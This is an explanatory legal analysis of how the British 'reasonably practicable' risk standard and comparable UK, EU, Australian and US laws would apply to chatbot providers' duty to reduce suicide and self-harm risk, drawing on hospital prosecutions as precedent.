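# What counts as reducing chatbot self-harm risk as far as reasonably practicable

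## What "reasonably practicable" means

Some people talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. A company that runs a chatbot can do a good deal to lower the chance that its replies contribute to a death or an injury. It can train the chatbot to answer differently, watch conversations for signs of a crisis, keep children out, or display a helpline number. Each safeguard costs something, and the company could always add another, so it needs a way to tell when it has done enough.

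The general standard in British safety law is that a duty-holder (the person or organisation responsible for controlling a risk) must reduce the risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Risk specialists more often write ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, treats the two as the same test. In its staff guide, *ALARP "at a glance"*, it tells staff to observe the difference only when they draft formal legal documents. The standard appears throughout the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and in many of the regulations under it, but the usual definition is older than the Act and comes from a court case about a coal mine.

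### The mine roadway

The Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. Mr Edwards, a colliery timberman, was walking along an underground roadway when part of its side fell and killed him. His widow sued the National Coal Board, the public body that ran Britain's mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such roadway secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it proved that doing better had not been reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary published by the Government of Barbados.

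The Board lost. The fall came from a hidden defect, so its officials may not have known that this stretch of wall was about to collapse. But more than half of the roads already had artificial supports, and CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case note from a legal advice organisation, reports that the officials had never considered whether supporting this one was reasonably practicable. The Board relied on the cost of supports in its defence, but it had not weighed that cost against the risk before the accident.

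Lord Justice Asquith described the weighing as a computation in which the owner places the "quantum of risk" on one scale and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. An owner who can show that the two are grossly out of proportion, with the risk "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice", has met the duty. "Reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible", so the owner does not have to adopt every safeguard an engineer could build. But because the risk is judged relative to the sacrifice, a small risk can still call for action if removing it takes almost no money, time or trouble.

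### Why costs may exceed benefits

This is not ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits outweigh its costs. HSE starts from the presumption that the duty-holder will adopt the safeguard, and only a grossly disproportionate sacrifice excuses leaving it out. The difference is easy to put in symbols. Let *C* be the sacrifice and *B* the value of the risk reduction, both in pounds:

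- Ordinary cost-benefit analysis: adopt the safeguard if *C* < *B*.
- ALARP: adopt the safeguard unless *C* > *k* × *B*, where *k* is greater than 1.

The multiplier *k* is the disproportion factor. HSE gives no simple formula for it, but allows a greater disproportion where the initial risk is larger. Suppose a safeguard would cost £1.2 million and remove risk worth £1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but to reject it under ALARP, the duty-holder would have to make the difficult argument that a cost 20% above the benefit is *grossly* disproportionate.

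HSE says that spending £1 million to prevent five staff from bruising their knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. The first costs £200,000 for each person spared bruised knees, and the second costs less than £7,000 for each life that could be saved.

That last figure assumes that the explosion would otherwise happen. If the chance of it over the life of the plant were one in a thousand, the same £1 million would prevent 0.15 deaths on average, or about £6.7 million per death prevented, and the answer would no longer be obvious. HSE calls its examples extreme and says that real decisions often set continuing costs against remote chances. Decisions about chatbots are much more like that, because the provider pays for a safeguard across every conversation and only a small fraction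 of conversations involve any danger to life.

The sacrifice does not depend on who is making it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which applies the same test to nuclear sites, does not consider whether a duty-holder can afford a measure, and it holds every duty-holder to the same standard whatever their size. On that approach, lack of money would not excuse a start-up from a measure that a large developer would have to take.

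In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, a 2011 Supreme Court case about workers' hearing loss, one judge called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On this view, the statute requires an employer to show that he did all that was reasonably practicable, but not that the cost of doing more would have been grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes the remark in support of a proposal by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which wanted the law to ask only whether a measure is proportionate. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had lobbied for that change. The dispute affects only safeguards that cost more than they are worth, but not grossly more. A duty-holder must adopt them under *Edwards* but might not have to under a plain test of proportion. Where a safeguard is worth more than it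 costs, both tests favour adopting it.

### Hazard, risk and what a chatbot is made of

HSE distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. A hazard is something that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with a measure of that harm. "This chatbot could encourage a suicidal user" describes a hazard. To determine the risk, an assessor must also ask how often that happens and what harm results.

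A deployed chatbot has several parts. The model is a large neural network trained first on a vast amount of text and then to answer in the way its developer wants. The provider puts standing instructions (the "system prompt") before the conversation. These instructions may set the tone, tell the model what to do when a user mentions suicide, or give it a character's name and personality. Most chatbots also have detection software, often a set of smaller models, that scores the user's messages or the replies for signs of danger and can block a reply, replace it or alert staff. The user sees only the app, with its accounts, age checks, notifications, time limits, links to a crisis line and, in many products, a memory of earlier conversations. One company may make all of these parts, or a small firm may rent the model from a large developer and build the rest itself, so the same model can be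 much safer in one app than in another.

It is more productive to treat the whole deployed chatbot, in conversation with people who may be vulnerable, as the hazard, because each of its parts is then a place to put a safeguard. An assessor should not stop at the user's suicidal thoughts, which may have begun long before the first message, or at the tendency of models to produce unexpected text. HSE applied the same reasoning to flammable liquids in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the regulator makes decisions about risk. It prefers to treat the storage of the liquid as the hazard, rather than the liquid's chemistry, because that leads to practical measures such as keeping less of the liquid, keeping a safer one, or storing it better.

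HSE expects duty-holders to deal with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm, not every imaginable one. ONR counts reasonably foreseeable harm even if nobody has been hurt yet, so a provider cannot wait for a first death before it starts its assessment.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. An assessor has to judge this risk, which will hardly ever be zero.

### Three regions of risk

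HSE uses its tolerability framework to judge how low the residual risk must be. It first published the framework in 1988 for nuclear power stations and extended it in 2001 to the whole range of risks under the 1974 Act. The framework has three regions.

- **Unacceptable.** The risk is too high whatever the benefits of the activity. The duty-holder must change the activity until the risk comes down, or stop.
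- **Tolerable if ALARP.** Society is willing to live with the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the duty-holder controls it properly. Here the weighing of risk against sacrifice does most of its work.
- **Broadly acceptable.** The risk is so low that any further reduction would probably cost grossly more than it was worth. The duty-holder should still keep watch in case the risk changes.

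HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" and says that some people may object to having a tolerable risk imposed on them. It considers both the danger to individuals and what it calls societal concerns, which could weigh heavily where the people at risk include children in distress.

The nuclear industry provides an example of the lowest region. In a consultation that opened in July 2026, ONR (2026) proposed a level of 0.1 millisieverts of radiation a year for anyone living or working outside a nuclear site. Under the proposal, inspectors should not seek additional safety improvements where a site meets that level. For comparison, the average person in the UK receives about 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. No equivalent level exists for chatbots. HSE has proposed numerical criteria only for very limited categories of risk, such as those involving deaths, so an assessor has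 no official number for non-fatal self-harm.

Harm remains possible in every region. HSE calls it a common fallacy that ALARP means no accidents or ill-health, and accepts that harm will sometimes occur even where a duty-holder has reduced the risk as far as the law requires. Only stopping the activity would remove the risk. A user's suicide therefore does not by itself prove that the provider fell short, and a provider with a clean record may have ignored a cheap and effective safeguard and simply been lucky.

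What is reasonably practicable can also change over time. HSE tells its staff to press for stronger measures if sound evidence shows that a hazard is significantly more dangerous than previously thought, and it accepts a relaxation if the hazard proves significantly less dangerous. New technology may make better safeguards available, so duty-holders should review the options from time to time, but they need not adopt the best one if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the protection it adds. Models and detection software change every few months, so a chatbot provider would have to repeat that review far more often than a boiler owner would.

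### The order of an assessment

HSE usually starts with good practice, meaning the standards of risk control it has recognised as satisfying the law in a given kind of case, rather than by putting a price on lives. A duty-holder who wants to do something else must show that it is at least as effective. This minimum applies whatever the risk estimate, so a provider could not use a low estimate to justify skipping a precaution that good practice includes.

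Sometimes existing good practice doesn't fully cover a risk, and HSE gives new technology as an example. The duty-holder should then follow whatever good practice there is and ask what more could reduce the risk. HSE presumes that the duty-holder will adopt each further measure, and tests that presumption from "first principles" by comparing the risk with the sacrifice the measure requires. This comparison often needs no arithmetic. If a measure is cheap and simple and reduces the risk significantly, the duty-holder should adopt it. If the cost is clearly very high and the gain marginal, the risk is probably ALARP already.

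Formal cost-benefit analysis comes last, for cases that are still unclear. An assessor converts the sacrifice and the risk reduction into money, compares them, and applies the tilted rule described above. HSE warns that such analyses contain many assumptions and uncertainties, and treats the result as only one consideration among several. Chatbots seem likely to reach this stage more often than most products, because HSE expects to need it for new technologies with potentially serious consequences.

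HSE wrote this guidance for its inspectors and policy staff, and does not expect the average duty-holder to read it. It says others are welcome to borrow its approach to decisions about risk, as long as they remember that a regulator's position differs from their own.

### Changes under way in 2026

HSE says on a page last updated in June 2025 that it is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, which date from 2001 and had minor changes in 2003. It is also turning the tolerability framework into web pages, with "no intent to change the principles". As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published replacement guidelines.

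A larger change may come from nuclear policy. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's response to the Taskforce, promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, to help nuclear employers work out what it means in practice. The government said it would consult by the summer and finalise any change before the end of 2026, without lowering the protection of workers or the public. It also set up an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, but barred the panel from considering changes to HSE's own framework, which regulators in other sectors use.

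The panel was due to report by June, but ONR was still waiting for its findings in late July. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a Centre for British Progress analysis that found some of the risk definitions were more than 90 days behind schedule. The promised definition is aimed at nuclear employers, but the phrase it would define comes from case law that applies far outside the nuclear industry, and Nail expects the reform to matter well beyond that industry too.

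## Finding which laws set this standard, or a similar one, for a chatbot

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have applied ALARP to a consumer chatbot. Several laws still bear on the risk that a chatbot contributes to suicide or self-harm, and a provider with users in several countries may have to comply with more than one. These laws differ in which chatbots they cover and in how far cost can excuse a provider from adopting a safeguard.

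### Britain's general safety duty

The 1974 Act protects the public as well as workers. Section 3(1) requires every employer, so far as is reasonably practicable, to "conduct his undertaking in such a way as to ensure" that people he does not employ are not "exposed to risks to their health or safety". The wording does not limit this duty to factories or machinery.

HSE's *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA* says the duty applies only if there is an employer or self-employed person, a risk to the health or safety of someone else, and a link between that risk and the conduct of the duty-holder's business. A company with staff is an employer, and a user whom a chatbot encourages towards suicide faces a risk to health or safety. It is less clear whether that risk arises from the conduct of the company's business. HSE says this depends on the facts of each case, and that it is very important,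 though not always decisive, whether the duty-holder can control the working conditions and the place where the activity happens.

Running a chatbot arguably falls under section 3 of the 1974 Act, because the provider operates the service throughout every conversation and can change the system prompt or the detection software at any time. However, the provider does not control the user's home or the troubles the user brings to the conversation. Prosecutors have used section 3 after suicides in hospitals, but a hospital controls the ward. A foreign provider could also object that the Act covers only work in Great Britain and some offshore activities, and that it runs its chatbot elsewhere.

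Even if section 3 applies, HSE would probably not be the first to act. HSE's *Priorities for enforcement of Section 3 of the HSWA 1974* (2003, revised 2015) gives the duty less priority in areas where other regulators have responsibilities, including consumer safety. HSE does not ordinarily investigate consumer goods if Part II of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 provides an adequate penalty, and it cites a 1975 ministerial letter saying that the safety of products sold to the public was not the responsibility of HSE's parent body. For dangerous leisure pursuits, HSE adds that people competent to judge a risk to themselves should be free to take it. A chatbot provider might make the same argument, but it fits badly where the user is a child or in a suicidal crisis.

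The policy leaves some room for exceptions. HSE's *Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc Act 1974* tells enforcing authorities that they should generally consider investigating if a breach probably caused or significantly contributed to an injury, and either the risk is high or the interests of justice call for action. When choosing who should lead, they are to consider whether the other regulator has the powers to keep the public safe, and who knows most about the risk. For some chatbots no other regulator has those powers yet, which is a reason for HSE to step in, but HSE's expertise is mostly in workplaces.

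An enforcement policy does not change the duty. A provider that ignored section 3 would be relying on HSE not to intervene after a death.

### "Proportionate" measures under the Online Safety Act

Parliament wrote a different test into the *Online Safety Act 2023*, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Section 10 requires services that carry users' content to take "proportionate measures relating to the design or operation of the service". The measures must prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content and "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks of harm the provider identified in its risk assessment.

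What is proportionate depends in particular on the findings of that assessment, including how severe the harm could be, and on "the size and capacity of the provider". This is more lenient to small companies than ALARP, at least as the nuclear regulator applies it, because a start-up can argue that a safeguard is too much for a company of its size. The section also contains no presumption in favour of the safeguard, so a provider could try to argue that a measure is disproportionate because it costs a little more than it is worth, an argument that would fail under *Edwards*.

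The Act covers some chatbots and misses others for reasons that have little to do with danger. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the rules if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, works through some products:

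- **Apps that let users publish characters for others to talk to** are in scope, because one user can encounter what another has made. Ofcom confirmed this in an open letter in 2024.
- **Replika**, a companion chatbot that talks to each user alone, seems to be out of scope.
- **ChatGPT's search function** may count as a search engine, but the boundary between searching and chatting is unclear. Ofcom itself has admitted that ChatGPT is in a grey area, MLex reported.

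So a user could have the same conversation about suicide with two companion chatbots, and only one of them might come under the Act.

Even if the Act covers a chatbot service, its safety duties may not apply to the chatbot's replies. On services where users share content, those duties concern content that users generate, and Winston Taylor doubts that the replies of a provider's own chatbot count. Content is also illegal under the Act only if it amounts to an offence, and most offences require a particular state of mind. Under the Act, a bot's output can amount to an offence, but the Act doesn't specify whose state of mind counts for text a bot wrote. If nobody had the required state of mind, there may be no illegal content for the provider to remove.

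Children have wider protection. Services likely to attract children must keep them away from harmful as well as illegal material, including content promoting or encouraging suicide or self-harm, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026).

### Closing the chatbot gap

On 16 February 2026 the government promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal content duties. According to Lewis Silkin, the promise followed an Ofcom investigation into sexualised images that people had made with the chatbot Grok. Ofcom could investigate Grok as part of the social network X, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, criticised the plan, saying that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would further complicate an Act he considered too prescriptive already.

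Parliament responded with section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It allows the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit the most serious listed offences. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content. It specifically permits changes to the provision about bots, so ministers could resolve the problem of intent. But section 248 does not itself place any duty on chatbot providers, so any new duty would have to come from the regulations.

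The government opened a seven-week consultation on 8 December 2026 and intends to lay those regulations in Parliament in 2027. The press release announcing the consultation, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), gives content that encourages or assists suicide as one of its main examples of what chatbots can produce. Once the services are in scope, Ofcom could fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

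The new power covers only illegal content and listed offences, so it does not extend the separate duty to keep lawful but harmful material from children. A standalone chatbot that agreed with a teenager that life was hopeless, without saying anything that amounted to the crime of encouraging suicide, could therefore remain outside the Act even after the regulations arrive. Section 3 of the 1974 Act has no such limit, because it applies to risk whether or not a particular sentence is criminal.

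In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. In *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, RPC expected the government to resist because it preferred regulation. Law firms have described the outcome differently. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* reports an offence of developing or making available chatbots that generate prohibited content, whereas Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* describes new offences aimed at generators of intimate images and of child sexual abuse material.

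### "Acceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties based on how risky a system is. Most chatbots are in its limited-risk tier, where the provider's main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, according to *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026), a study of how design choices change a health chatbot's legal status. Article 9, on risk management, applies only to high-risk systems, and a companion chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because some of its users are suicidal. A support chatbot would become high-risk mainly by qualifying as a medical device in Class IIa or above, which the Act automatically treats as high-risk. The Act also bans manipulative systems.

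Where Article 9 applies, the provider must reduce the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, until it is "judged to be acceptable". It must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Taken literally, that is stricter than ALARP, because many safeguards are technically feasible but very expensive. However, the Act limits these duties to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or through the information it supplies, which might allow it to take some account of cost.

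The wording is a compromise. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, required providers to reduce risk "as far as possible", a phrase from medical device law. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this was unworkable, and they could cite a precedent. Before 2010, the international risk management standard for medical devices treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP, so manufacturers could consider cost. The Commission objected, and the standard's European edition then ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction could stop. Some consultants told clients to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document.

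Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that because a provider can always add one more safeguard, companies will still choose where to stop under a rule that ignores cost, but the rule will encourage them to hide how they chose. They prefer a reasonableness test, taken mostly from negligence law, that weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and how much less useful they make the product. This is close to ALARP, and could be a middle way between unlimited risk reduction and leaving the matter to the provider. But it lacks ALARP's strong bias towards safety, and a provider could satisfy it without showing gross disproportion.

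Fraser and Bello y Villarino also set out the best objection to their own view. Under a reasonableness test, the provider's own engineers would often decide how much a reduction in risk is worth, and their employer saves money whenever they resolve a doubt in favour of doing less. Fraser and Bello y Villarino answer that regulators should give detailed guidance and that the people affected should have a say. That seems right for suicide risk, but the test then depends on the quality of that guidance, and there isn't yet much of it for chatbots.

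The final Act kept the European Parliament's phrase about technical feasibility but dropped the Parliament's proposal that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable. Providers still have to guess how much weight to give cost.

Others want a stricter rule than either of these. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) write about autonomous robots that keep learning after deployment, but their main argument also applies to chatbots. Developers may apply every available method and still be left with a risk that society will not accept. They argue that the residual risk must be limited and justified, and that the assessment must remain open to revision. They compare it to a playground, where children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer makes sure they can't fall far or land on anything hard. A defender of ALARP can reply that HSE's framework already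 has a region of unacceptable risk, but nobody has said where that region begins for a chatbot, so the reply is weak for now.

### When a support chatbot becomes a medical device

EU medical device law still requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but it defines the phrase, which the AI Act's first draft did not. Manufacturers must reduce risks as far as they can "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". Official guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical tool, whose manufacturer need not lower its power to make it safer because the tool would then stop working. A chatbot that refused all conversation about suicide might present a similar problem, because it could turn away people who would have benefited from talking. However, cost alone does not appear to excuse a manufacturer from reducing a risk, which makes this the most demanding of the European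 tests.

Medical device law applies to few chatbots. Whether software is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which the manufacturer declares and regulators assess. Marsfeldt and colleagues give the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory in an ice lolly but a medical device if its maker intends it for holding down a patient's tongue. A general-purpose chatbot is not a medical device, even if many people use it as a therapist. A chatbot that offers general facts about depression probably isn't one either, but one that tailors treatment advice to a particular user may well be.

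A device's class depends on the harm an error could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if an error could seriously worsen someone's health, and to Class III if an error could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A chatbot that advised suicidal patients on their treatment would therefore be difficult to place below Class III, which involves clinical evidence and a full outside audit. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised generative health chatbots. As of September 2024, none had approval as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia, yet 59% presented themselves as medical experts, using words like "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their names or descriptions.

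### Australia

Australia has written the British test into statute. Section 18 of the Work Health and Safety Act 2011, a model law that every state and territory except Victoria has adopted, defines "reasonably practicable" as what someone could reasonably have done after weighing all the relevant matters. These include the likelihood of the risk, the degree of harm, what the person knew or ought to have known about the risk and the ways of reducing it, and whether those ways were available and suitable. The duty-holder assesses the risk and the available safeguards before considering what those safeguards cost, including whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate to the risk".

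Because the Australian statute itself refers to gross disproportion, a duty-holder there can't use the argument from *Baker v Quantum Clothing* that judges added it. The statute also covers what a duty-holder "ought reasonably to know", so a chatbot provider could not excuse itself by saying that it had never tested how its model replies to suicidal users, if a competent provider would have done so. The Act protects members of the public from work that a business carries out, much as section 3 does in Britain, and it raises the same unanswered question of whether running a chatbot counts.

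Australia's chatbot-specific rules are more definite than a general duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and so easier to apply. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered industry codes in September 2025 that took effect in March 2026. They require companies to prevent their companion chatbots from exposing children to sexual, suicide or self-harm material, including by checking users' ages. Breaches can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025 the Commissioner also ordered four companion chatbot companies, including the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they were protecting children. The codes are narrower than the general duty, however, and do much less for a suicidal adult.

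### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the 1974 Act that protects the public, so most of the pressure on providers comes from lawsuits and new state laws.

In a negligence suit, the question is whether the company took reasonable care. The usual starting point is *United States v Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Judge Learned Hand suggested that an owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. This is equivalent to setting the previous section's disproportion factor *k* at 1. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that courts rarely do this calculation and instead aim to avoid an obvious mismatch between precaution and risk. Still, the British rule is more likely than the American one to require a safeguard that costs slightly more than it is worth.

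US product liability law often requires a similar comparison. In many states, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. A claimant might argue, for example, that an app should have ended a role-play once the user mentioned suicide. Software companies have often argued that they provide a service or publish speech, neither of which is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over a teenager's death to continue to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its replies.

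California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars the operator of a companion chatbot from letting it engage with users without "a protocol for preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The law does not weigh this requirement against its costs. When a user expresses suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide, the protocol must include directing them to a crisis line or another source of human help. The definition of a companion chatbot depends on whether the system can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, so it may cover some general-purpose assistants. Injured users can sue for the greater of their actual losses and $1,000 per violation.

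This is stricter than ALARP in one way, because an operator can't justify not having a protocol by saying it costs too much. It is less strict in another, because an operator that has and publishes a protocol may have met that part of the law even if a cheap further safeguard would have prevented more harm.

Other states have followed. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson counts nearly a dozen states with laws that require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and connect users to help. State attorneys general usually enforce these laws, but California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington also let individuals sue. Several of the laws require "evidence-based methods" of detection, and Connecticut's will require "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding. None of the laws sets a threshold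 at which the chatbot must end the conversation.

Hanson doubts that anyone knows what "evidence-based" means here, since she knows of no scalable, highly accurate method for predicting suicidal intent outside clinical settings. She adds that detection requires companies to infer and store facts about users' mental health, which state privacy laws increasingly restrict. ALARP could count that loss of privacy as part of the sacrifice, while a fixed rule leaves the operator to reconcile the detection requirement with privacy law.

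The attorneys general of Kentucky and Texas have also acted against chatbot companies. In January 2026, Kentucky's Russell Coleman sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, alleging that it broke consumer protection law and put children in danger, including by exposing them to encouragement of self-harm. In August 2025, Ken Paxton of Texas announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio for allegedly marketing chatbots as mental health tools. Consumer protection law is largely about whether a company misled or mistreated its customers, so a court could decide such a case without considering whether one more safeguard would have been worth its cost.

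### One safeguard under each test

The table shows how the laws differ, using the earlier example of a safeguard that costs £1.2 million and removes risk worth £1 million. It assumes that each law covers the chatbot. The answers are interpretations of the legal wording, since no court has ruled on such a case.

| Law | Must the provider adopt the safeguard? |
|---|---|
| Section 3 of the 1974 Act (Britain) | Yes, unless a 20% excess is somehow gross |
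| Work Health and Safety Act (Australia) | Yes, for the same reason |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Perhaps, depending on the severity of the harm and the provider's size |
| AI Act, Article 9 (EU) | Probably, if it is technically feasible |
| Medical device law (EU) | Yes, unless it worsens the balance of benefit and risk |
| Negligence (US) | Probably not |
| SB 243 (California) | Only if the required protocol depends on it, and then at any cost |

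If the same safeguard cost £600,000, every test that weighs cost against risk would favour adopting it. Which law applies matters much less for cheap safeguards than for expensive ones.

### Dividing duties between the model's maker and the app's builder

If an app builder rents its model from a developer, each company would be responsible under section 3 for its own undertaking, and the app builder could not necessarily blame the developer. In *R v Associated Octel*, a 1996 House of Lords case that HSE cites, a chemical company had hired a contractor to repair a tank, and a fire badly burned one of the contractor's workers. The Lords upheld the chemical company's conviction because the repair was part of running its own business. By analogy, a company that rents a model to talk to its users is still conducting its own undertaking when the model replies.

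The developer has less control over the finished app. It may not know how old the users are or what character the model is set up to play. But only the developer can retrain the model, and it can refuse to supply customers who deploy the model dangerously. It would be odd if renting the model out relieved the developer of responsibility for what it still controls.

Other laws assign the duties more explicitly. The Online Safety Act places them on the provider of the service, though Winston Taylor notes that it is unclear who this is when a chatbot relies on another company's search engine. California's law applies to the operator that makes the companion chatbot available, so a developer that only rents out its model seems not to be covered. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give technical information to companies that build on it. The company that puts the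 finished system on the market under its own name is normally the "provider" and has the main duties. If an app builder gives a general chatbot a medical purpose that makes it high-risk, the builder takes on the provider's duties under Article 9.

American courts can hold both companies liable. In *Garcia*, the claimant also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed technology to Character.AI. The judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could divide responsibility between the companies.

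## How courts have applied the standard to suicide risk in hospitals

Several British courts have punished hospitals for doing too little to prevent suicide. The main prosecutions rely on section 3(1) of the 1974 Act. They are the closest precedents for a chatbot, but not very strong ones, because the reasoning comes mostly from sentencing remarks, which do not bind other courts. Most of the hospitals also pleaded guilty, so nobody had to argue in detail about what was reasonably practicable.

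### Eleven deaths in Essex

In November 2020, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust, a public body that runs mental health wards, pleaded guilty to failing to manage certain physical hazards on the wards so far as was reasonably practicable between October 2004 and March 2015. Eleven inpatients died using those hazards during that period. A predecessor trust had run the wards, but Essex Partnership inherited its liability.

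In *Regina (Health and Safety Executive) -v- Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust*, the sentencing judge, Cavanagh (2021), distinguished between preventing suicide on a ward through medical care, including counselling, which was not at issue, and preventing it by removing opportunities. A 2002 government strategy explained that removing opportunities works because some people act on impulse, and the impulse may pass if the means are not to hand. Inpatient deaths of the kind at issue in the Essex case fell by 56% across England between 2004 and 2013.

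The Trust had plenty of warning. In 2006 the Department of Health alerted hospitals to the danger of one type of fitting. The Trust's own audit rated it a high risk in 2011, and a patient died in November 2012 after using one. An internal investigation then called for a thorough review, but the Trust did not install suitable replacements until July 2015. The risk manager said the Trust had been thinking of replacing the larger unit to which the fitting belonged, so replacing the fitting first would have been a waste. A chatbot provider could easily make the same excuse for leaving a known fault alone when a new model is due in a few months.

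The audits recorded the same risks year after year. Often nobody acted on them, even where the remedy was fairly simple. Some risks had no rating, and others had different ratings at different sites. The 2007 audit rated one hazard "low". Staff later altered the furniture in a way that made it more dangerous, but nobody reassessed the hazard, and a patient died in December 2008. Another died in similar circumstances a year later, and the Trust did not fully fix the problem until 2014.

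Money for this work came from a fixed annual budget. The risk manager's team worked down a list of priorities until the money ran out, and the Trust sometimes took part of it back. The Trust spent nothing from this budget in 2011 and £29,800 in 2012. Under ALARP, by contrast, the risk determines how much the duty-holder should be ready to spend. Even so, Cavanagh found that the offence did not result from cost-cutting.

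He accepted the defence's point that no hospital can eliminate the risk, since a very determined patient may find a way that nobody anticipated. He also accepted that not everyone on a mental health ward is a suicide risk, so the hospital must balance safety against decent living conditions. That balance is still difficult. HSSIB's *Mental health* (2026), published in November by England's patient safety investigation body, investigates how hospitals can protect people at risk of self-harm while respecting their dignity and human rights.

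Neither point excused the Trust, because its failures were much more basic. Cavanagh assessed its culpability as "high", the category just below the one for deliberate or flagrant breaches. He arrived at a fine of £4 million, then reduced it to £3.25 million for the Trust's cooperation and later improvements, and to £2.25 million because the money would come out of patient care. A one-third discount for the guilty plea brought it to £1.5 million. A commercial chatbot company could not expect the £1 million reduction for providing a public service.

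### Relying on observation in Glasgow

NHS Greater Glasgow and Clyde, Scotland's largest health board, pleaded guilty in June 2023 over the death of a man in January 2020, two days after he was detained in hospital. The court fined it £235,000. HSE (2023) said the board had no suitable risk assessment of the physical hazards on the ward. It had relied on clinical measures, such as assessing and observing the patient, when the regulations required it to combat the risk at source by removing or replacing dangerous fittings.

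According to COPFS's *Health board fined after patient's death*, a statement from the Scottish prosecution service, nurses kept at-risk patients under "enhanced" observation. That approach had some logic, but observation fails whenever a nurse is late or distracted, while removing a fitting removes the danger it poses. The board began remedial work after the death, but the offence continued for another two months while the hazards remained. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent would be to leave a model prone to encouraging suicidal users and rely on detection software to catch its worst replies.

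A risk assessment has to cover the person as well as the place. Betsi Cadwaladr University Health Board in North Wales was also guilty under section 3(1) and was fined £200,000 in December 2023. According to HSE's *North Wales health board fined after failings resulted in woman’s death* (2023), a thorough assessment on admission would have identified a change in the patient's condition and her risk of self-harm.

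### A contested trial in London

North East London NHS Foundation Trust and one of its ward managers, Benjamin Aninakwa, went on trial at the Old Bailey over the death of a 22-year-old woman in July 2015. In June 2025, after a trial of seven and a half months, the jury acquitted the Trust of corporate manslaughter and Aninakwa of gross negligence manslaughter. It convicted both of health and safety offences, the Trust under section 3(1) and Aninakwa under section 7, which requires employees to take reasonable care for other people's safety. The Trust had offered to plead guilty to the section 3 charge if the prosecution dropped the manslaughter charge, but the prosecution refused.

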